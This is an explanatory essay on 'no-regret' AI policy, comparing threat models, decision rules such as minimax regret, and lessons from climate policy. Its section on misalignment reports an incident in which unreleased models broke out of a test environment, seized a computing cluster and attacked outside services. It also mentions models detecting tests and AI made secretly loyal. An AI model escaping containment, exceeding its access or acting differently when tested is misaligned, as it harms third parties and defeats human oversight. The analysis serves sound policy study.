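# No-regret AI policies: measures defended as useful whichever AI threat proves most serious

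## What is a no-regret AI policy, and which fears must it serve?

A no-regret AI policy is a measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks under every account of AI catastrophe that its supporters consider. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control, a terrorist with a capable model, a reckless race between companies or states, or a small group that uses AI to seize power. The usual examples of no-regret policies are transparency from AI developers, incident reporting, technical staff inside government, and the means to test models. The term is also used in an older debate about climate change. A "low-regret" measure is one that may bring a small loss under some of the accounts.

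For example, California and New York both require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. People who worry about AI systems with unintended aims want to know how a company keeps control of its models, and those who worry about biological weapons want to see the safeguards against misuse. Those who fear a race want some assurance that careful companies are not losing ground to rivals that quietly skip the tests, and those who fear concentrated power want outsiders to know what the companies are doing. Companies had already been writing such documents voluntarily, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, so the laws require little that is new.

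All four people might back the same law for different reasons, which would make it a bridging measure. The term describes only who supports a measure, so a bridging measure may turn out to do nothing. A targeted measure, such as a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, addresses only one danger.

### The four threat models

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause an AI catastrophe, how, and what would stop it. The four models here overlap. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts bad futures into families such as misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and allows that several could happen at once.

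Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The fear is that training gives a model the wrong aim, or a harmful way of pursuing the right one, that testing fails to detect the problem, and that a company then provides the model with credentials, computing power and work to do. The severe case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

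A small version of this route has already happened. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, stresses that the agents did whatever helped them complete their tasks, and began leaving each other notes in a file store along the way, but never set out to betray anyone. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, describe a worse case that could follow, in which a company puts a model with harmful tendencies in full charge of building more advanced ones. Policy can block this route before a company starts using a model internally, through tests and limits on what the model may access, or soon afterwards, through monitoring and incident reports.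 Tests are becoming less effective because models now recognise more often that they are being tested.

In misuse, a model follows the instructions of someone who wants to do harm, supplying knowledge or labour they lacked for a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The attacker must still get hold of materials or find a way into a target, so there are several places to intervene. Developers can train models to refuse and can guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and software maintainers can patch holes before attackers exploit them. But Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that in biology AI can help attackers faster than defenders, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply quickly, while defenders mostly lack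 factories and physical infrastructure, which it can't.

Concerns about an AI race combine two fears with opposite remedies. One is that competition makes everyone cut safety, because a company that pauses to test loses ground while its rival carries on and creates the danger anyway. Rivals could avoid this if they could see and trust each other's restraint, which requires agreements and technology to verify them. The other fear is that a hostile state wins, and the remedy is to stay ahead. A race does much of its damage by worsening other threats, because hurried developers take less care. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) therefore identifies milder competition as a possible way to reduce the risks of both AI takeover and catastrophic misuse.

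Power concentration means a small group, company or government using AI to gain control that others can no longer check. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning. A leading company could keep its best models for internal use, let them pull further ahead of public ones, and use that lead to gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank where Fist and Khan work, calls this risk speculative but takes it seriously. *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to them. Its remedies include audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what models can do, and security against insiders who might tamper with training, and someone worried about rogue AI would want many of the same measures.

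That overlap is encouraging, but reducing one threat can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* centers on the worry that successful alignment may make misuse easier, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a bad user too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread through society about as other technologies have, describe a similar conflict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Keeping powerful models in few hands might contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate the market, while releasing models openly spreads power but makes a dangerous system harder to contain.

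### Choosing before the experts agree

Governments that wait for experts to settle which threat is real will probably wait a long time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

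*Why They Disagree* (2025) traced the arguments of opposing experts back to their points of disagreement. On existential risk, the disputes were mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about which outcomes people want. One dispute is whether society's habit of fixing a technology after it goes wrong can work when a failure leaves no second chance. Evidence can in principle settle this kind of question. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve the differences in worldview, and they object to weighing the threats by probability because there is no class of similar past events from which to estimate the odds.

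Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Winter and Bullock add that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write lawful, flexible powers, so a government that starts when the danger is plain will probably finish too late. No-regret measures are appealing because they would be useful whichever AI threat proves most serious.

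### Four claims under one label

Calling a measure "no-regret" may mean that it helps under every threat model, does no harm under any, is cheap, or keeps later options open. Advocates easily switch between these meanings, but a measure can satisfy one and fail another.

A policy can be harmless without helping against every AI threat. DNA screening, for example, damages no camp's cause, but it does nothing about a company that hoards its best model. It would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for robust policy, which is that a measure stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" if its key assumptions fail, but it would not meet a stricter requirement to help against every threat.

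Transparency has the opposite difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as unconditionally helpful, and most people in the field would agree. But *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark reports on, suggests that it can backfire. In the paper's model, two firms develop a technology, and each step forward raises the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is the rational sort that would stop if the other did. When the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, every equilibrium ends with them stopping. At middling levels of trust, faster news gives each firm a reason to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. More transparency can then destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restores it only once detection is very fast. The model is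 stylised, and it concerns knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which is different from a published safety policy. Still, even transparency, the standard example of a no-regret policy, may help at some levels and do harm at others.

Whether a policy is no-regret is a separate question from whether it is cheap. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation while keeping the burden on innovation low. They argue that a 5% chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution would repay the spending many times over. A measure can also cost the government almost nothing and still close off choices. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed the states' options without setting any federal rule in their place. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

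Option value, the idea behind the last of the four claims, is the worth of being able to choose later with better information. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI is equally likely to need strict control or not, and that the right policy is worth V and the wrong one nothing. A government that commits today gets V/2 on average. If it instead spends c on preparation and waits, it has a probability q of learning which case is true before it has to act. It gets V if it learns and an average of V/2 if it doesn't, so its overall average is V/2 + qV/2 − c. Preparation is worthwhile if c is less than qV/2, ignoring any harm done during the wait, and the result depends mostly on q. Reporting duties and government testing are attractive partly because they raise q, by making a warning more likely to arrive and to reach someone who understands it. If the catastrophe comes without a warning that anyone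 can interpret, q is close to zero and the option is worth almost nothing.

### Three versions of the idea

The IFP report of August 2026 came in answer to an open letter. A month earlier more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Fist and Khan were unsure that slowing down would be wise, so they looked for preparations that would make sense either way. They propose that any measure should:

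- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically handicapping the more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

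The cost criterion is the no-regret idea itself, and it addresses one uncertainty, whether the risks of automated research will arrive at all. The last two criteria add concerns about the AI race and power concentration as constraints. IFP uses these criteria to make 23 recommendations in seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification technology, resilience, the US lead over China, and international cooperation. Many are unsurprising. For example, IFP recommends that Congress legislate for incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and give at least $84 million a year to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government.

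On China, however, Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, including closing the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American hardware. They estimate that the US has about ten times as much accessible computing power as China and leads in capabilities by about eight months. They also estimate that tighter controls could raise the computing advantage above a hundredfold and, together with measures against the copying and theft of models, could extend the capability lead past two years. That would give the US more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

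For someone who most fears a hostile state leading in AI, export controls are about as low-regret as policy gets. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, class them as nonproliferation, which they reject as unenforceable and as a source of single points of failure. Someone who fears the race itself could reasonably see the controls as an escalation. Even the criterion about cautious countries favours them only if the US is assumed to be the cautious one. Calling the controls "low-regret" therefore depends on a particular view of the threat, which others need not share.

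Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions: that there is a real possibility of transformative AI, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years; that its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain; that a technology with such military uses will inevitably need some government oversight; and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. They argue that governments should therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, better hiring and secure model weights. The burden can be very light. They estimate that an abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have obliged about five companies to send one email every few months.

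Winter and Bullock decline to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could turn them on its opponents. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be abusing such powers to punish a domestic company. Wider powers would keep many options open, and for years much of the writing on AI governance favoured them because a runaway system or an engineered plague calls for quick executive action. But once power concentration is on the list of fears, capacity to understand AI looks close to no-regret, while power to command it does not.

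*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers twenty options for Europe that its evaluators judged strong across five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. Some, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, would fit any list of this kind. Others, such as a single European capital market, have little to do with any threat model. CFG asks what strengthens Europe's position in every future, so its options are robust for Europe, much as the chip controls are robust for the US. CFG also warns against picking options individually, because they depend on each other. This fits poorly with the no-regret idea, which normally means that each measure is worth having even if nothing else passes.

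The best argument for a common core of policies is that people with opposite premises support similar measures. Winter and Bullock think transformative AI may be close, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. Yet their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also lists transparency requirements, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government as "no regret" policies. This agreement doesn't prove that the measures work.

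### The rival approaches

The simplest alternative is to leave AI to the market and rely on existing law and voluntary standards to deal with failures. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this view, since they accept that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths from air pollution. But almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and governments will eventually regulate a technology with comparable military uses. If they are unprepared, they are likely to regulate it harshly and badly.

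Strict precaution, by contrast, forbids anyone to build a system until they can show it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do, that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They admit to relying here on a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, which will not do much to reassure anyone who thinks AI is an exception.

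Anticipatory regulation, which tries to write the right rules ahead of time, has a poor record. A 1992 US law on home taping, for example, was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed because of personal computers. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, similarly argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that regulation locks in the assumptions of the people who wrote it. He opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, because he was not confident in the threat, but came to support its successor, SB 53, after he saw evidence of the threat in OpenAI's first reasoning model. When critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that dodged hard trade-offs, Ball replied that this was exactly the right posture for the moment.

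Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident in the case for strict regulation will think optionality does not go far enough, but suggests that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That is reasonable as long as the modest measures do not use up the political will needed for stronger ones.

Two questions therefore matter more than whether a given list looks sensible. One is whether such measures can win the support they need to be adopted. Hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of AI models, as Winter and Bullock observe, yet a Senate bill to set up a federal evaluation programme had no serious chance of passing. The other is whether the measures are enough. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out and attacked other companies.

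## How can a policy be tested for robustness when the main threat is unknown?

Insurers don't know whose house will burn down, but they can estimate from their records roughly how many will, and set prices accordingly. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe. According to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure with probabilities, and thought that numerical probabilities did not apply where a decision-maker lacks the statistics. Planners now use the term "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree even on the basic ways the future might go.

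A government that doesn't know which AI threat will prove most serious can still list the threats and its possible measures, then judge how much good each measure would do under each threat. It then needs a rule for choosing among the measures. There are several reasonable rules, and they often lead to different choices.

### Rules for choosing without agreed odds

Let w(a, s) be the benefit of measure a if s turns out to be the main threat. Manski (2019) sets out the standard rules in similar notation in *Econometrics for Decision Making*.

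The least controversial test is dominance. One measure dominates another if it does at least as well under every threat and better under at least one. Almost everyone agrees that a government should avoid dominated measures, but ruling them out usually leaves several to choose from.

To compare measures by expected value, analysts give each threat s a probability p(s) and choose the measure a with the largest probability-weighted average benefit, Σ p(s) × w(a, s). This works well when people agree on the probabilities.

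The maximin rule is to choose the measure whose worst possible result, min over s of w(a, s), is best. It needs no probabilities. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), which frames it as minimizing the largest expected loss. Wald thought this reasonable when probabilities do not exist or the decision-maker does not know them.

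Leonard Savage thought maximin "ultrapessimistic", and *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is the origin of the alternative, minimax regret. The regret of measure a under threat s is the gap between a and the best available measure for that threat:

R(a, s) = max over b of w(b, s) − w(a, s)

The rule is to find each measure's largest possible regret, max over s of R(a, s), and choose the measure with the smallest value.

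Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a good reason to prefer regret to maximin. Suppose every option does terribly in one disaster scenario, and the options differ only slightly there. Maximin selects the option that does slightly better in the disaster, even if another is far better in every other scenario. Regret excludes the part of the disaster that no choice could have prevented.

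Savage also complained that maximin can leave people acting as if they were completely ignorant, however much evidence they collect. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where maximin ignores the results. Minimax regret, by contrast, comes close to choosing the treatment that did best in a balanced trial. This difference matters for AI policy because much of the case for transparency and incident reporting is that governments will learn from them.

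### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They stand for units of risk reduction, and a negative number means that the measure makes the threat worse.

| Measure | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Worst result | Equal-weight average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transparency and reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B: access limits run by security agencies | 4 | 8 | −4 | −4 | 2.67 | 8 |
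| C: a halt to frontier training | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.33 | 4 |

In this example, transparency helps a little against every threat. Access limits keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they also let security agencies decide who may use the most powerful technology. A halt helps a lot against misaligned future models and less against the misuse of existing ones, but it does not change who holds power today.

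No measure dominates another, because each is the best under one threat. A is the maximin choice, with a worst result of 3. C is the choice by expected value with equal weights. A measure's regret under each threat is the gap between its score and the best score for that threat, which is 12 for misalignment, 8 for misuse and 3 for power concentration. The regrets are 9, 5 and 0 for A; 8, 0 and 7 for B; and 0, 4 and 3 for C. The largest regrets are 9 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C, so C is also the minimax regret choice.

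A is a "no-regret" policy in the everyday sense because it does better under every threat than doing nothing, which would score 0 in every column. Yet it has the largest regret of the three in Savage's sense, which compares a policy with the best thing the government could have done instead. If misalignment turns out to be the main threat, a government that chose A over C will have given up 9 of a possible 12 units of protection.

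### When the halt is politically impossible

If no government could get a halt adopted, C would no longer be an option, and the best available score against misalignment would drop from 12 to 4. A's largest regret would fall to 5, while B's would be 7. A would then beat B, although neither measure had changed and B was ahead when the halt was available, with a largest regret of 8 against A's 9.

The ranking of two options can thus depend on what else is on the list. This is called menu dependence, and it is the standard objection to minimax regret. Removing C was bound to change the decision, because C was the winner. More troublingly, adding an option that nobody would choose can also change it. Suppose the halt is back on the list, but enforcing it would take a world authority with sweeping powers, so it scores −10 on power concentration. Its largest regret is then 13, which rules it out.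 But it still scores 12 against misalignment, so A's largest regret is 9 again, B's is 8, and the rule chooses B. Someone who wanted security agencies to control access could therefore get that result by adding a proposal for a halt that had no chance of being chosen.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Anderson and Zachary show that if a measure is strictly the best under even one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by inventing another option. They worry about this because planners use the rule for infrastructure, including the yearly choice of projects to strengthen Britain's electricity grid, and firms with projects to sell could game it.

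One reply is that the objection assumes, without showing, that menu dependence is a fault. Manski reports the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a rule can't be condemned for violating an axiom without considering the context of the decision. Manski adds that the test should be whether menu dependence leads to worse outcomes, and that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. The rule can also be gamed only in limited ways. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option cannot change a minimax-regret choice, so a shop could not sway the choice by placing an inferior product next to the one it wants to sell. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a version of minimax regret on a similar principle, that options that are never strictly best should not matter. The false halt in the example works only because it really would be the best measure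 against misalignment.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy, and a large literature followed. Anderson and Zachary conclude from this work that any rule that avoids probabilities will sometimes violate an axiom that looks reasonable. They also prove that a rule based only on regrets that meets a few mild conditions can avoid menu dependence only by becoming an expected-value rule with some set of probabilities. A government therefore cannot easily avoid both problems.

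Menu dependence is a practical problem for AI policy as well as a technical flaw, because people disagree about which policies are feasible. Two people could accept every number in the table and still argue bitterly about transparency laws. One thinks a halt is achievable and sees A as a poor substitute, while the other thinks a halt is a fantasy and sees A as the most sensible choice available. They disagree about what is politically possible, though their dispute may sound like one about how dangerous AI is.

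Feasibility is also a matter of degree. Suppose a government can pursue either a halt or transparency, and a campaign for a halt succeeds with probability f and otherwise achieves nothing. With equal weights on the threats, the halt is worth 5.33f on average, so it beats transparency only if f is above 56%. For someone certain that misalignment is the main threat, the halt is worth 12f, so f needs to be above only 25%. Someone certain that the main threat is power concentration would never choose the halt. The frontier-company employees who asked for the means to pace automated research were, in effect, trying to raise f.

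### Robust Decision Making

A table with three measures and three threats is far too small for real policy. Robust Decision Making (RDM), developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, tests plans against thousands of possible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world, and that analysts should instead use computers to find out where a plan would fail. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps, which can be illustrated with an imaginary law that makes frontier developers report their safety tests every three months.

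The first step is for officials, companies and critics to agree on what the law is meant to achieve, what the alternatives are, and what they don't know. The unknowns may include how fast models will improve, how often tests will miss a dangerous tendency, and how quickly officials can act on a report. The participants don't have to agree on the answers, but analysts need a model that links these unknowns to results.

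In the second step, a computer generates cases by testing the law under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns, and records how well the law does in each.

In the third, called scenario discovery, analysts search the results for what the failures have in common. They might find that the law fails mainly when a company goes from first tests to heavy internal use of a model in less than three months and officials have no power to act before the next report. The analysts have then found a scenario worth worrying about without deciding beforehand which one was the most frightening.

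In the fourth step, people weigh the tradeoffs of fixing the weakness. They might require a notice before internal deployment, then repeat the cycle with the revised law until they reach a version they can accept. They have to consider probabilities again here, but for a much narrower question. People who cannot agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe may well agree on whether companies could deploy a new model internally within three months.

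Some fixes are worthwhile only if conditions worsen. For these, planners choose signposts, which are observable signs that a plan's assumptions are failing, and decide beforehand how to respond to each. In the example, a signpost might be the time companies take to start using new models internally, and a fall below four months could trigger the notice requirement. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for AI emergencies and says governments should revisit their plans whenever conditions cross previously agreed signposts. Without such a process, it warns, governments are likely to react to whichever risk is getting attention at the time.

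Most AI rules do not have signposts in this sense. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) found that the prominent US, Chinese and EU frameworks they examined all allow for revision but do not specify what information should lead to it. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a system to the AI Act's high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues accept that this vagueness has some advantages, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. They also point out that a plan to adapt later is difficult when the response works best early, before there is much evidence. Closing borders, for example, works best at the start of a pandemic and does little once the disease is everywhere, so a signpost is useful only if it appears while the response can still work.

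### Calculation and judgement in AI policy

Climate research provides an example of a full regret calculation. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 different structures for the models that link the economy to the climate and found the best emissions policy for each. It then calculated how much each policy would lose under every other structure, and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. It found that accounting for model uncertainty favoured faster cuts. Maximin is less popular in this field, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods, considers it often too conservative.

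AI policy has no comparable set of models. The closest thing to such a calculation is in a paper by the economist Li Gan. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) imagines a company that at first uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants more safety research with limited loss to customers, and may have to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan uses minimax regret to choose the shares, and finds that committing early is only slightly worse than choosing with full knowledge, unless safety research also makes models more capable.

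Gan also finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also slows capability research, so the policy performs well whether the danger is large or moderate. Gan makes clear that the inputs to these calculations are judgements about risk. The only catastrophe in the model is loss of control, so the results don't show whether the policy would work if the main threat were misuse or a coup.

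Most other work that promises robust AI policy relies on expert judgement. CFG's twenty options for Europe are a good example because CFG published its method. CFG began with more than forty candidate policies. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and assessed how it would fare in each of the five scenarios, including whether it could backfire. They also gave their overall confidence in each policy and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty that looked strong across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. If three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the policy as potentially controversial but did not automatically drop it.

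This is a sensible way to organise the opinions of seven people, and CFG describes it as judgement rather than modelling. But the method does not calculate regret and could not easily do so. CFG warns that it may have left out important policies that suit only one scenario or face prohibitive political barriers. A halt to frontier training would probably do both, and the process would then discard C before anyone could compare A with it.

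Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses RDM to criticise the safety policies that frontier developers publish. Mengesha argues that these policies contain a good deal about how a company will prevent disaster but very little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. They also treat hazards separately, so they have no plan for, say, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios and each organisation would file an "if-then" plan giving the threshold at which it would act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and organisations might forfeit a bond if they failed to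 act when their own threshold was met.

The registry is attractive because it does not require agreement on probabilities. A company that thinks loss of control very unlikely can still state what it would do if it happened. Mengesha points to experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing enough once they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. Knowing how others will respond might help. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans they do not intend to carry out. Mengesha argues for stress-testing but does not run any stress tests in the paper.

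Others have tested policies by playing them out. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises at RAND in which 119 officials, analysts and experts faced a pandemic from the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends the less demanding test of trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. It thinks many proposals fail this test. Both methods expose missing powers and unrealistic assumptions well, but each exercise or story covers only one future. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios with existing RDM software, which would come much closer to what Lempert has in mind. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and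 Promoting Stability* (2026), calls for measures that would avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, but it too rests on expert argument.

### What the tests can hide

Whoever lists the threats strongly influences the result. The worked example left out race concerns. Suppose it had a column for a hostile state taking the lead, in which transparency scores 3, access limits (B) score 5 because they protect the technology, and a halt (C) scores −6 because the rival does not join in. C's largest regret rises to 11, and B becomes the minimax-regret choice, even though it makes power concentration worse. B also wins narrowly when the threats are weighted equally.

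Adding more scenarios may help less than it seems. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners set a few continuous quantities, such as budgets, only a few scenarios determine the minimax answer. With two quantities, three scenarios are enough under their assumptions, however long the full list is. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. RDM reduces this problem by searching for dangerous combinations of unknowns, although someone still has to decide which unknowns to model.

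Averaging scores can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a panel gives the halt 0 on power concentration, because it leaves power where it is, and the other half gives it −10, because someone would have to enforce it. The minimax-regret choice is C under the first group's scores and B under the second's. If the analyst averages the two scores to −5, B and C tie with a largest regret of 8, which neither group's scores would produce. The analyst would do better to publish both versions.

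*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey in which 29 European AI experts separately rated how desirable and how probable various policies were, and explained their reasons. The policies they wanted most, such as greater citizen participation, were often ones they thought less likely and less feasible, a gap that a single score would have hidden. Very few of the experts came from industry, so their views on what is feasible may not be typical.

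A more basic complaint is that robustness ignores how likely each threat is. A policy should get little credit for working against a danger that is almost certainly imaginary. This criticism is fair to maximin and minimax regret, which treat remote possibilities the same as probable ones. RDM handles the problem better by calculating how likely a threat would have to be to change the decision. In the original table, if exactly one of the three threats proves to be the main one, C has a higher expected value than A whenever the probability of misalignment is above 25%. A is the best of the three only if the probability of power concentration is at least 39%. People who disagree about the exact probability of misalignment might still agree on whether it is above 25%.

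People who can agree on rough limits for the probabilities can take a middle course. They can consider every set of probabilities within those limits, find each measure's largest average regret, and choose the measure for which it is smallest. If everyone accepts that misalignment is at most 10% likely, A's figure falls from 9 to 5.4 and C's stays at 4, so C is still the choice, but by a much smaller margin.

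### Choosing several measures together

So far the government has had to choose one measure, but real governments can pass several. Suppose again that a halt is impossible, and that the benefit of passing both A and B is the sum of their separate benefits.

| Package | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| A only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
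| B only | 4 | 8 | −4 | 7 |
| A and B | 7 | 11 | −1 | 4 |

A government using minimax regret would now choose both measures instead of A alone. Transparency offsets most of the harm that access limits do to the balance of power, but a cautious government using maximin would still choose only A. If the halt becomes possible again, a government using minimax regret would choose all three measures.

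Adding transparency (A) improves every package by 3 in every column, so any package without A is dominated by the same package with A. This is the best argument for no-regret measures. It gives a government a reason to add transparency to whatever else it does, but not a reason to adopt transparency alone.

The result changes if the measures compete for the same money and staff. Suppose the government must divide a fixed effort between A and B, and benefits rise in proportion to effort. Maximum regret is lowest, at about 2.9, when seven-twelfths of the effort goes to A and five-twelfths to B. Putting everything into A would raise it to 5, and putting everything into B would raise it to 7. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a similar result for treatments such as medicines or job training. A minimax-regret policy gives a treatment to only some people if the evidence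 leaves open whether it helps or harms, and to everyone or no one if the direction of the effect is clear.

Judging measures one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in the other if it does not. Each project is worth doing under minimax regret when judged alone, but only one is when they are judged together, because doing both would cost 6 if the first scenario occurs. Two AI policies that guard against the same threat could have the same problem, and a method like CFG's would miss it, since CFG says its scoring does not capture how options depend on each other.

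Real benefits will rarely add up either. Access limits would matter less during a halt, and good reporting might prevent some of the abuses that make access limits dangerous. Even measures that cost little can compete for political support. If passing A uses up the support that C would need, the government has to choose between them, and A's regret is 9 again.

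## What did no-regret policy achieve in climate change?

Governments have been adopting no-regret measures against climate change for more than thirty years, long enough to check whether the measures delivered what their supporters promised.

In January 1989, ten days after George H. W. Bush became US president, Secretary of State James Baker addressed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Baker said the world probably shouldn't wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty about global warming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, he also wanted the first steps to make sense on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the obvious example, because it would reduce oil imports and the trade deficit as well as carbon dioxide emissions. All Our Yesterdays' *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on a climate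 history blog, describes the speech as a call for "no regrets" action. By 1991 the phrase was prominent enough for Bush's White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, to use it in a title. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) set out the administration's proposals.

Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the IPCC, warned in 1989 that efficiency would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, and their use was still growing.

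The *Summary for Policymakers* on economics in the IPCC's Second Assessment Report of 1995 defines no-regrets measures as those whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, at least equal their cost to society, leaving out any benefit from slowing climate change. Suppose insulating a house costs $1,000 and saves $800 in heating and $300 in harm from local pollution. It passes the test. If it saved only $500 in heating, it would fail, even if the avoided warming were worth another $400 and made the insulation a good investment overall. The comparison is with doing nothing, so this is not regret in Savage's sense. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must also not lock a country out of a better option.

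The term later spread to adaptation, which means preparing for the climate change that happens anyway. Stéphane Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) argues that the forecasts engineers want will not be available soon, and examines five ways to manage without them. One is to choose no-regret strategies, which bring benefits even if the climate doesn't change. The others include reversible options and cheap safety margins. Hallegatte (2010) uses Paris as an example. The city could spend heavily on preparing for a hotter climate and waste the money if the heat never comes, or wait and face large retrofitting bills if it does. Better building standards and most measures against disasters are worthwhile in either case.

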